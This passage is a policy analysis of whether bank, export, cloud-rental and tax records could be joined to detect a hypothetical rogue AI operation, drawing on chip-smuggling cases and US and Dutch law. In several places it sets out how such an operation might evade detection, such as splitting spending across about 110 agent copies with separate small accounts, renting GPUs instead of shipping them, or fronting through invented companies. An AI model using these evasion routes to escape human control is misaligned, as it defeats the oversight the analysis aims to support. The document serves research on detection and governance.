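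Detection requires less of sellers than a ban does. A seller can skip the identity check and still keep usage logs and a payment record, as the company that rented out those three servers presumably did. An investigator could later join these records to others if the seller still had them and was willing or legally required to hand them over.

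## US agencies that join bank reports with chip export records

The US government already compares bank reports with export records to catch companies that send restricted goods to countries such as Russia and China. Banks report suspect transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, in confidential suspicious activity reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues export licences and investigates people who export without them. Exporting advanced AI chips to China requires a licence, so this comparison is the closest existing practice to joining payment records with AI hardware records.

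### How the agencies make the join

FinCEN and BIS publish warning signs of a kind of offence and choose a key term, a short code that banks include in any report about it. Investigators can then search for the code instead of reading every report banks send to FinCEN. BIS agents compare the people and payments in those reports with their own enforcement data, and can also check export declarations and licences.

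| Date | Document | Code | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2022 | Joint alert | FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS | Exports to Russia and Belarus |
| 19 May 2023 | Supplemental alert | FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS | Exports to Russia |
| 6 November 2023 | Joint notice | FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT | Evasion of export controls unrelated to the war in Ukraine |

FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* was published on 8 September 2023, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Analysis Reveals Patterns and Trends in Suspected Evasion* (2023). For the Russian code, it counts 333 reports that mentioned the alerts, which financial institutions filed between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023 and which described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. That is about six reports a week, at an average of $3 million each. The dollar total may be too high, because it can include payments that never went through and reports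 that update earlier ones.

The banks usually couldn't tell what their customers were exporting, so they worked out each customer's line of business from account information, invoices and their own research. In one example, an American maker of parts for moving fluids received wire transfers from Russia until October 2022, and then from a company in Central Asia. The payment records showed the change of payer, and BIS could look up what the manufacturer was shipping and where.

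FinCEN credits the combined data with starting new investigations, strengthening existing ones and leading to seizures. BIS also used the reports when adding names to its Entity List, which restricts exports to specific foreign companies and people. But FinCEN doesn't say how many investigations or seizures there were, or how many reports concerned innocent customers, so nobody outside government can tell how often the reports were right.

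These figures concern Russia, not AI chips. FinCEN and BIS introduced the global code in *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), more than a year after the first American controls on AI chips took effect in October 2022. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, expected the code to produce more investigations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* (2023). No count comparable to the Russia figures appears to be public for that code.

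### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia GPUs to China. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

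The payments to Hao Global should have looked strange to a bank. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that the company had been dormant from 2014 until October 2024. It then received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. KEDT (2025) reported that the US Attorney called it a shell company with virtually no assets.

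CyberScoop reports that some of the money from China passed through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Some of the chips also went through Singapore and Malaysia, so a bank that compared the payments with the shipping papers might have found that the countries matched.

The most detailed public account of the purchases and shipments is a *Criminal Complaint* by O'Neill (2025), a BIS special agent. It describes an unnamed Houston company whose dates and dealings match Hao Global's. That company bought at least $60 million of GPUs from a technology company that The Wire China identifies as Lenovo. Hsu flew to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect chips, then sent paperwork describing them as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

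Each company or agency had a different part of the record:

| Holder | What its records showed |
|---|---|
| Banks | A long-dormant company received over $50 million from abroad |
| Seller | A Texas company bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs |
| Warehouse company | The number, weight and size of pallets, usually without their contents |
| US customs | From March 2025, exports of "adapters" that supposedly needed no licence |

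A company in Texas can buy these GPUs without an export licence, and ordinary adapters don't need one either. Investigators can detect the offence only by connecting the purchase to the shipment.

Public records don't show what first alerted investigators. Commerce agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, as Covering Katy reports, so they knew about at least one shipment by then. The largest seizure that O'Neill describes began on 10 May, when a representative of the warehouse company told agents that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey and another 26 were on their way. Two days later, an undercover agent watched workers cover Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a brand that apparently didn't exist. Agents then removed more than $30 million worth of GPUs and other equipment.

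The only financial check O'Neill describes came after the seizure. On 16 May, agents visited the shipping company that was sending the "adapters" to Canada. Its export declarations named a Colorado company as the American party to the sale. That company's address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it, and agents found no valid bank account or business activity. The absence of a payment record was useful evidence because a genuine exporter of expensive equipment would normally have a bank account.

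Comparing the bank records with the carrier's papers might have revealed another connection about two months before the warehouse visit. A Hong Kong logistics company had paid the Houston company at least $1.5 million directly. A bill of lading, the carrier's record of a shipment, from mid-March named the same Hong Kong company as the recipient of 23 "Sandkyan Adapter Group" items. However, $1.5 million was only about 3% of the money that Hao Global received from China. Chinese companies sent other funds indirectly, for example through front companies, and a search for matching names would have missed those.

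O'Neill's affidavit doesn't mention a suspicious activity report. Investigators may still have used one, because the reports are confidential and O'Neill states that the affidavit leaves out some of what investigators know.

The smugglers' reaction to the seizure produced more evidence than the records alone could have. According to a second *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), they thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips. One offered $1 million to get the chips back but insisted on an inspection first. Prosecutors say Yuan helped organise the inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company.

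### Other chip cases

In a smaller case, the Justice Department alleges that a group exported 400 Nvidia A100 GPUs to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, of ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The department says the transfers funded the scheme but doesn't say they led investigators to it. Even if a bank did report them, agents intervened only after all 400 A100s had left.

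Another alleged scheme lasted much longer. The Justice Department accuses two people of using a California company, ALX Solutions, to export GPUs and other technology to China from October 2022 to July 2025. If the allegation is true, the exports began in the month the chip controls took effect and continued for more than a year and a half after banks received the global reporting code.

Comparing records also works badly if the same lie appears in all of them. In a 2026 case in Georgia, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. The Daily Signal reports that the defendants allegedly named Thai companies as the buyers. If the order, invoice and export declaration all name the same Thai company, the records agree, and an investigator has to find out whether that company wanted the servers or trace the money back to whoever paid for them.

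The person lying may work for the seller. In a separate case, the Justice Department charged a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert AI technology. If the charges are true, investigators couldn't have relied on the manufacturer's staff to report suspicious orders.

### What Nvidia could see

Nvidia knows more about its chips than any bank does, but it also loses track of them after they are sold. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that senators from both parties questioned Huang about chips reaching China when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told them, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and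 national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He said Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

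In NPR's account, Nvidia first learned of the problem from a government investigation. Huang said Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, and that it was learning from media reports about companies Megaspeed may have worked with. Bank records might have shown payments between Megaspeed and those companies, but NPR doesn't mention any.

The rules have also changed since the Gatekeeper arrests. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for some older AI chips for China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The Wire China notes that many of the Gatekeeper chips were a model the government had decided to allow. A payment from China for such chips is therefore weaker evidence of smuggling than it was in 2025, and a bank would need to know whether the buyer had a licence.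 *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that BIS announced new controls in November 2026 aimed at chips that reach China by that route.

Senators were also concerned about customers who use chips without importing them. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. When a developer rents a server this way, there is no new chip shipment to compare with the payment, and the same would be true of a rogue AI operation.

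### How much an operation has to spend

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a developer could avoid limits on AI training by spreading chips over many small sites. Each site would have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, too little to count as a large cluster under any proposed rule. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that this could work technically but considers financial and procurement intelligence very well suited to uncovering it. A secret training run would need between millions and billions of dollars' worth of hardware, as well as buildings and staff. Rahman argues that purchases on that scale by private organisations in market economies are easy to detect.

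Rahman doesn't set a minimum cost for this to work. Rahman's examples range from $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ operations to $3.8 billion for one of 10²⁶, and include $441 million for a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The table compares some of these costs with the spending of the very active API agent described earlier, which is $2,250 a month, or $27,000 a year.

| Operation or report | Amount | Multiple of the agent's yearly bill |
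|---|---|---|
| Secret training run on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B | $441 million | 16,300 |
| Chips in Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | 5,900 |
| Average bank report about Russian exports | $3 million | 110 |
| Smallest secret training run Rahman lists | $1.6 million | 60 |
| Eight rented H100s for a year | $192,000 to $247,000 | 7 to 9 |
| The API agent for a year | $27,000 | 1 |

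Rahman doesn't test the claim about financial intelligence, but the smuggling cases offer a rough test. Gatekeeper was a private purchase of the size Rahman has in mind, and investigators caught it, though not especially quickly. Hsu was shipping chips by November 2024, and the first known stop came three months later. The 400 A100s also show that a scheme funded with a few million dollars can complete some exports before anyone intervenes.

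Gatekeeper better fits another of Rahman's arguments, that a secret training operation spread over hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and maintain the hardware, and any of them might report it. The Gatekeeper smugglers needed warehouse staff, drivers and workers to change the labels, and agents learned about the New Jersey pallets from one of the companies that handled them. Rahman therefore recommends rewarding whistleblowers, and notes that the US Senate has passed a bill to reward reports of illegal chip exports.

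O'Neill explains that exporters must file a declaration for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence. Rahman prices a single A100 at $7,000, so even one chip sent abroad should have a declaration. But people who rent chips, or who buy them in the United States and use them there, don't have to file one.

So heavy spending by an operation doesn't necessarily help investigators. Renting seventy-two B200s would cost about $6 million a year at the prices given earlier, more than the transfers in the A100 case. A bank might find such payments unusual for a new company with no obvious income. But BIS would have no export declaration connecting the customer to the chips, so investigators would have to ask the cloud provider.

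The public cases suggest that the method can work for hardware bought and shipped across a border when the spending reaches a few million dollars. Its value is doubtful at a few hundred thousand dollars, since many legitimate companies buy a server or two. At a few thousand dollars a month, it is effectively useless because the operation doesn't need to ship anything. Banks using a warning sign broad enough to include its payments would also file far more than the six reports a week they filed about Russia.

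A group of agents could spend much more in total without becoming easier to detect. About 110 copies of the API agent would together spend $3 million a year, the average amount in a Russian export report. If each copy paid its own bill from its own bank account, no account would show more than $2,250 a month in payments. Rahman argues that investigators can detect split-up chip purchases much as they detect split-up cash deposits. The proposed remedy is to audit organisations suspected of hiding purchases, but investigators of a rogue AI operation may not know of any organisation to audit.

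Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN also withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying details for much smaller international transfers and to apply the requirement to cryptocurrency. The plan might have made small payments easier to trace.

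## What US law allows to be joined

An agency must follow one law to get a customer's cloud records and another to get its bank records. Suppose a new company pays a cloud provider $16,000 a month and lists a single owner, whom nobody has met. Its bank notices that the money arrives in small transfers from strangers, and the provider notices that the company's eight GPUs are never idle. The FBI would want both sets of records, but it doesn't know the company exists.

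Whether US law allows a join depends largely on whether someone has already singled out a customer. A targeted join starts from a named customer or known account and looks for the same customer's records elsewhere. A bulk join compares everyone's records to find suspicious-looking customers. US law provides several ways to do a targeted join. It also allows some bulk joins, mostly because no statute forbids them.

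### Between the bank and the cloud provider

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 provides the strongest protection for sharing. It lets financial institutions that register with FinCEN tell each other about possible money laundering or terrorist activity, and shields them from liability if they follow its rules.

FinCEN issued new guidance in June 2026 on what banks can share with each other under Section 314(b). According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026), suspected fraud qualifies even if the bank can't identify particular proceeds being laundered. Banks may exchange names, system alerts and technical data in real time, even about someone who isn't a customer of the bank receiving the information. The U.S. Treasury gives IP addresses and "multiple accounts with the same or similar identifying information" as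 examples of what banks can share. Anthropic used similar clues to group its covert customers' accounts.

A cloud provider can't take part in Section 314(b) sharing. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* limits the protection to financial institutions and their associations, and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* specifies that these institutions must have anti-money-laundering duties under the Bank Secrecy Act. That covers banks, casinos and money transmitters (including most cryptocurrency exchanges), but not companies that rent out computers. Amazon and Google own licensed payment companies that could probably register, but the protection wouldn't extend to their cloud divisions.

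A technology company might still run the exchange through which banks share information. Jones Day's *FinCEN Broadens Uses of Safe-Harbor Protections for Sharing of Information* (2020) reported that FinCEN's 2020 guidance let a non-financial company form and operate an association of financial institutions. FinCEN has since rescinded and replaced that guidance, so anyone planning such a service would need to confirm that this is still allowed. Even if it is, the members sharing information would have to be financial institutions.

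Section 314(b) also limits what banks can share by subject matter. An operation that hacked computers or paid with stolen cards would give the bank a suspected crime to report to its peers, and so probably would one that lied to open its account. But being outside anyone's control isn't one of the crimes that section 314(b) builds on, so a company with a real owner, accurate paperwork and income from freelance programming would give the bank no such crime to report. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, said in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the June guidance should give banks the clarity they need to share but isn't binding the way a law or regulation is.

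Before the bank tells the cloud provider anything, it has to consider the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which requires banks to notify customers and let them opt out before passing their personal information to an unaffiliated company. One exception allows disclosure "to protect against or prevent actual or potential fraud". The act protects only individuals who use the bank for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't cover the company in the example. The bank's lawyers may still hesitate, because the fraud exception lifts only this act's restriction. It doesn't protect the bank against a claim for breach of contract or defamation, unlike section 314(b), which does so when banks share information with each other.

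The bank may also have filed a suspicious activity report. Federal rules forbid it to tell the provider that the report exists, but the ban doesn't cover the underlying facts. The bank could say that 300 strangers had funded the account, but not that it had reported them to FinCEN. Banks that share information under section 314(b) face the same ban, as McDermott notes, unless they are preparing a joint report.

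Information can move more freely in the other direction, from cloud providers to banks. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which describes GPU rental well and probably an AI company's API too. It restricts what these companies may voluntarily disclose to a government, but expressly lets them disclose customer records, as opposed to the contents of communications, to anyone else. Under this act alone, a cloud provider could send a bank the names and card numbers of every customer whose GPUs ran all month. The provider's own privacy promises or a state privacy law might forbid that, and few providers would want the publicity.

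This means the bank could include what it learned from the provider in its suspicious activity report, and the usage record would reach FinCEN without a subpoena. But if the provider sent the data to the bank in order to get it to the government, a court might well treat the bank as a go-between and the disclosure as illegal.

### From the companies to the government

A cloud provider that wants to give records directly to the FBI needs one of the act's exceptions. It may disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone at risk of death or serious injury, or when disclosure is necessary to protect its own rights or property. The providers that Charles Parks cheated could have relied on the second exception, since he owed them millions of dollars. A provider would have much less reason to use that exception against a rogue AI operation that paid its bills on time.

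Without an exception, the agency has to demand the records, and the legal standard rises with how much they reveal:

- With a subpoena, it can get the customer's name, address, session times, length of service, assigned network addresses and means of payment, "including any credit card or bank account number".
- For more detailed records, such as hour-by-hour GPU usage, it needs a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
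- For the customer's files, or the requests it sent to an AI model, it should expect to need a warrant based on probable cause.

The subpoena is the important one for a join because it gives the agency a bank account number. The agency can take that number to the bank instead of having to match a cloud customer to a bank customer by name and country.

The Right to Financial Privacy Act limits federal agencies' access to bank records. Congress passed it in 1978, two years after the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution doesn't protect a customer's bank records. An agency that wants an individual's records generally has to notify that person, who can object in court, although judges can delay the notice and grand jury subpoenas are largely exempt. The act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so an operation that uses a company to look respectable loses that protection.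 The company in the example has no rights under the act, and neither did Hao Global, the Texas company in the chip-smuggling case.

If the agency has a name but doesn't know which bank to ask, it can use section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act. It must certify that it has credible evidence linking the suspect to money laundering or terrorist activity. FinCEN then sends the name to thousands of financial institutions, normally every two weeks. They search accounts from the past 12 months and certain transactions from the past six, and report only whether they have a match. The agency still needs a subpoena to see the records. No equivalent search system exists for cloud providers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes the cloud identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, but even that rule would mainly make providers collect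 and report customer details.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can use a "John Doe" summons to demand records on a group of people it can't name. It needs a judge's approval and a reasonable basis for believing that members of the group broke tax law. The IRS used one to demand three years of records on all American customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In 2017 a court narrowed the demand to accounts with at least $20,000 of a given type of transaction in a year, which still covered more than 14,000 people. A summons for every customer that rented eight GPUs and paid from a new account would be similar. But the IRS couldn't justify it by suspecting that an AI was running outside human control, because that isn't a tax offence.

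### The cybersecurity exception

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets banks, cloud providers and government agencies exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as the addresses of machines that control an attack. Companies can share these with the government and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), "among themselves". The Act applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the Stored Communications Act doesn't prevent this sharing. According to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), the Act shields companies from lawsuits and regulatory penalties, and the shared data often includes personal information about people affected by an intrusion.

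For an operation that breaks into computers, this act may be the best legal basis for joining records quickly. The bank and the provider could compare the network addresses behind a stolen card and a suspicious server without waiting for a subpoena. They would have to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat, which might include much of a payment record. Under the act, merely breaking a consumer service's terms isn't a cybersecurity threat, so it might not cover an operation whose only offence was opening an account under an invented name.

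The act is in force until 11 December 2026, and Congress has been renewing it through short extensions. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. If the law lapses, companies could still share whatever other laws permit, but they would lose the act's protection from lawsuits.

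### From one agency to another

Once the government holds both records, the main statute is the Privacy Act of 1974. It generally forbids an agency from disclosing a person's record to another agency without that person's consent. One exception allows disclosure when the head of a law enforcement agency makes a written request that specifies the record and the investigation. Another allows disclosure for any "routine use" that the first agency has announced in advance and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't protect companies.

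The Privacy Act's strictest safeguards are the computer matching rules that Congress added in 1988, but they normally wouldn't apply to a search for rogue AI operations in bank and export records. The rules require a written agreement between the agencies, approval by an internal board, and an independent check of the result before an agency acts against anyone. However, they define a "matching program" mainly as a comparison used to check eligibility for federal benefits, recover debts, or compare government payrolls.

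The rule for bank reports is looser. The Bank Secrecy Act requires the Treasury to make them available to other agencies on request, for purposes consistent with that law. BIS can therefore run its key-term searches without naming a suspect first. These searches are a bulk join, but they cover only transactions that a bank has already found suspicious.

In March 2025 President Trump tried to make it much easier for agencies to join their records. Executive Order 14243 told agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" in order to find waste, fraud and abuse, and to remove internal rules that blocked that access. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it can cancel an agency's own guidance but can't override the Privacy Act or the tax code.

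The dispute over tax records involved a bulk request under a statute written for targeted ones. Immigrant groups sued in March 2025, after news reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted addresses from the IRS. In April, the IRS agreed to give ICE the addresses of people under criminal investigation. In February 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement. Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, wrote for the court that tax law allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request. The request must include the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the legal authority for the investigation, and the reason the information may be relevant. Only officials personally working on the investigation may use the address they receive. The court judged the agreement as written and did not decide whether the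 agencies had followed it.

Bramwell (2026), in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*, reports that ICE asked the IRS for 1.28 million records in the summer of 2025 and received more than 47,000. The law requires the requesting agency to supply an address, so that the IRS opens the records only of people the agency has already identified. The IRS's procedure accepted any request with a five- or nine-digit number in the address field. This recreates the record-linkage problem, because a ZIP code alone can match thousands of people. A district judge found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, or in roughly nine out of ten disclosures. The IRS admitted sharing information when ICE's parent department hadn't supplied enough data to identify people with certainty.

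The same appeals court unanimously upheld the block on 8 September 2026. Judge Patricia Millett joined both rulings, according to All Rise News and the February opinion. The rulings are consistent because the agreement was probably lawful on paper but the bulk procedure was not. A Massachusetts court had also temporarily blocked the sharing in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*.

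ICE's request did concern particular people. Listing a million of them doesn't make a join targeted if nobody checks each one.

### What the Constitution requires

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police need a warrant for most searches. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that obtaining a customer's cheques and deposit slips from a bank isn't a search, because the customer has voluntarily shown them to the bank. Under this rule, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, Congress decides how much protection payment records get.

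The Court has since made exceptions for location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. The police had no suspect for a robbery at a credit union, so they got a warrant that required Google to find every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court ruled by six votes to three that this was a search, even though the data covered only two hours. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

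The ruling matters here because the police started with a pattern and used it to identify a suspect. An agency looking for a rogue AI might do the same by asking every cloud provider which customers ran eight GPUs all month and then asking banks who paid. Law firms have read the case broadly, as in WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) and Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. But the decision concerns location data, which the majority, repeating *Carpenter*, called "qualitatively different" from bank records, and *Miller* still stands.

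Cloud records fall in between. The majority compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when they sit on Google's servers. A customer's stored files and requests to an AI model seem to belong in that group. A bill for 5,840 GPU-hours looks more like a bank statement, since it reveals little about anyone's private life and the provider wrote it for its own purposes. But phone companies also keep cell tower records for their own purposes, and the Court protected those. Nobody can be sure how the Court would treat detailed usage logs, or a file that combines them with payment records and reveals more than either.

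Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but criticized the distinction between location data and bank records. He asked why bank records are "truly shared" with a bank when location data isn't with Google, and he doubted that most Americans think they have no privacy in their bank records. He would ask whether the records are the customer's own papers or effects. If a majority took that view, bank records might gain protection too.

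Public blockchain records have the least protection. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), a federal appeals court applied *Miller* and held that users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in Bitcoin transactions on the public ledger or in an exchange's records of them. An agency may search the whole ledger for unusual wallets without asking a judge, and needs legal process only to make an exchange identify a wallet's owner.

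The *Chatrie* majority also allowed for emergencies, in which the police can sometimes search without a warrant. An ongoing attack on a hospital by a rogue AI might qualify, but a rogue AI quietly renting servers probably wouldn't.

### Whether to compare everyone's records

Civil-liberties groups object to searches that start with everyone's records. EFF, a digital rights organisation that filed a brief in *Chatrie*, calls the Google searches a form of dragnet surveillance. The history of tax law supports this concern, because Congress restricted the IRS after the Nixon White House used tax information to harass its enemies. A later government could likewise use a joined file of everyone's payments and computing against its opponents. Liberal Currents' *Guardrails for Democracy*, an opinion article, argues that the Trump administration has violated the Privacy Act and exposed its weaknesses,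 so statutory limits may not be enough once the file exists.

Sharing records can also lead people to avoid creating them. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* reports a warning that immigrants who fear enforcement will stop filing tax returns. Similarly, honest customers who disliked the surveillance could move to sellers that keep fewer records, leaving investigators with fewer records to join.

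Supporters of bulk comparison can answer that it needn't create such a file. Under section 314(a), banks search their own records and report only matches, and Google withheld names until the last stage. An agency could likewise ask for anonymous results first. Justice Jackson's opinion in *Chatrie* shows that this process would still need a judge's oversight. The warrant in that case let the police choose whose data to examine more closely, and they cut their list from 19 users to nine only because Google insisted. Anonymous stages protect people if a judge approves each step towards a name, but those approvals take time.

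The security argument for broader rules is that targeted rules require a suspect, and investigators may never identify one in a rogue AI operation. If the operation spreads its purchases over several invented companies, no bank or provider has enough evidence to justify a request about any of them, and the damage could be done before anyone identifies a suspect. In a related argument about fraud, the Treasury says financial institutions are often the first to see suspicious activity and need to share information quickly.

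The known investigations began without a bulk join. Spam led researchers to the spammers' banks, Anthropic found its covert customers in its own logs, and a warehouse company told agents about the smuggled GPUs. Opponents can cite these cases in reply, but the argument is weaker than it seems because an operation that only a bulk join could reveal wouldn't appear among the known cases.

A compromise would let each company search its own records for suspicious patterns, which these laws generally allow, and let an agency request a join only for the customers those searches flag. That works if the list is short. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the cloud provider flagged 100,000 legitimate customers along with six rogue ones. Sending all those names to the banks would amount to a bulk join, and it would repeat ICE's mistake unless somebody reviewed each name. The law's distinction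 between one suspect and everyone is therefore most useful when the first signal flags few legitimate customers.

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Join | One named suspect | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Bank to bank | Yes, with protection from lawsuits, if both have registered and suspect laundering, fraud or terrorism | No protection for sharing whole customer lists |
| Bank to cloud provider | Yes, for suspected fraud, but without section 314(b) protection | Not for individuals without notice and a chance to opt out; the same act doesn't cover company accounts |
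| Cloud provider to bank | Yes, for records but not contents | The Stored Communications Act allows it; contracts or state law may not |
| Cyber threat indicators between companies, or to government | Yes, until 11 December unless Congress renews the law | Indicators only, not customer lists |
| Cloud provider to government | Yes, with a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the record | No general power; a search by pattern is legally unsettled |
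| Bank to government | Yes, through a suspicious activity report, section 314(a) match or subpoena | Only standard reports, such as those on large cash transactions |
| Bank reports with export records | Yes | Yes, for everyone whom a bank has already reported |
| Tax records to another agency | Yes, if the request meets every condition in the tax code | No |
| Public blockchain with an exchange's records | Yes, with legal process for the owner's name | The ledger, yes; the owners' names, no, apart from court-approved tax summonses for a defined group |

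## What European law allows to be joined

US law mostly lets companies and agencies use the records they hold unless a statute forbids it. In Europe, a company or agency needs a legal basis to handle data about a person, and a government that links databases has to show that the link is necessary and proportionate. A Dutch court and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court have applied that test to systems that joined records about large numbers of people. Both ruled against the government, but neither objected to joining records in itself.

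### A fraud system nobody could check

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") was a Dutch government tool for finding people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax authority and others could ask the social affairs minister to link their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, from debts and pensions to housing and health insurance. The system worked in four steps:

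1. A foundation combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. A computer gave points for signs of fraud and flagged every total above a cutoff.
3. The foundation restored the identities behind the flags and passed them to government analysts.
4. The analysts decided who merited a "risk report", which could stay on a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the people concerned.

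Rarer signs received more points, although a rare sign doesn't necessarily indicate fraud. The government said its signs had worked in practice but gave the court no way to check this.

Privacy groups, two writers and a trade union challenged the system under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. The court partly agreed with the government, accepting that fraud was a pressing problem, that linking databases was a suitable response, and that risk profiles aren't unlawful in themselves.

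The government lost on proportionality. Because the signs and the scoring model were secret, neither the court nor a flagged person could check a result. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside the 17 categories. Each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent reviewer assessed the join as a whole in advance. The government had also used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, and the court couldn't tell whether the safeguards against bias were adequate without seeing the model.

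The government had kept the model secret so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour to it. A rogue AI operation could also adapt if it knew which purchases raised an alarm. The ruling leaves some room for secrecy, because the court objected to a hidden model without other legal safeguards to compensate. Independent inspection of the model might be a sufficient safeguard, though the court didn't say so. The court also distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which judges had accepted comparisons of a limited set of data using objective criteria. A comparison of payment cards and GPU use would be closer to those cases than to SyRI.

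### The Dutch partnerships act

The government did not appeal. It then passed a wider law on data sharing, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which took effect on 1 March 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) explains that the act covers four existing partnerships against crime and complex social problems. One is the Financial Expertise Centre, whose taskforces bring together prosecutors, police, two financial investigation bodies and seven banks.

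The text of the act, Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), addresses several of the court's objections:

| Objection to SyRI | Rule in the act |
|---|---|
| The signs and the model were secret | Partnerships that analyse data automatically must explain their patterns, indicators or other logic to the public |
| Nobody could retrace a result | Partnerships may not use algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check |
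| Nobody independent reviewed the whole join in advance | A committee must review the lawfulness of new kinds of processing |

The last rule may not go far enough. The Hague court objected that SyRI's steering group could only advise and consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraudsters. Under the implementing decree, Staatsblad's *Besluit gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), the partners appoint the new committee's members and can depart from its advice if they give reasons. An independent auditor must also examine each partnership, but only after two years.

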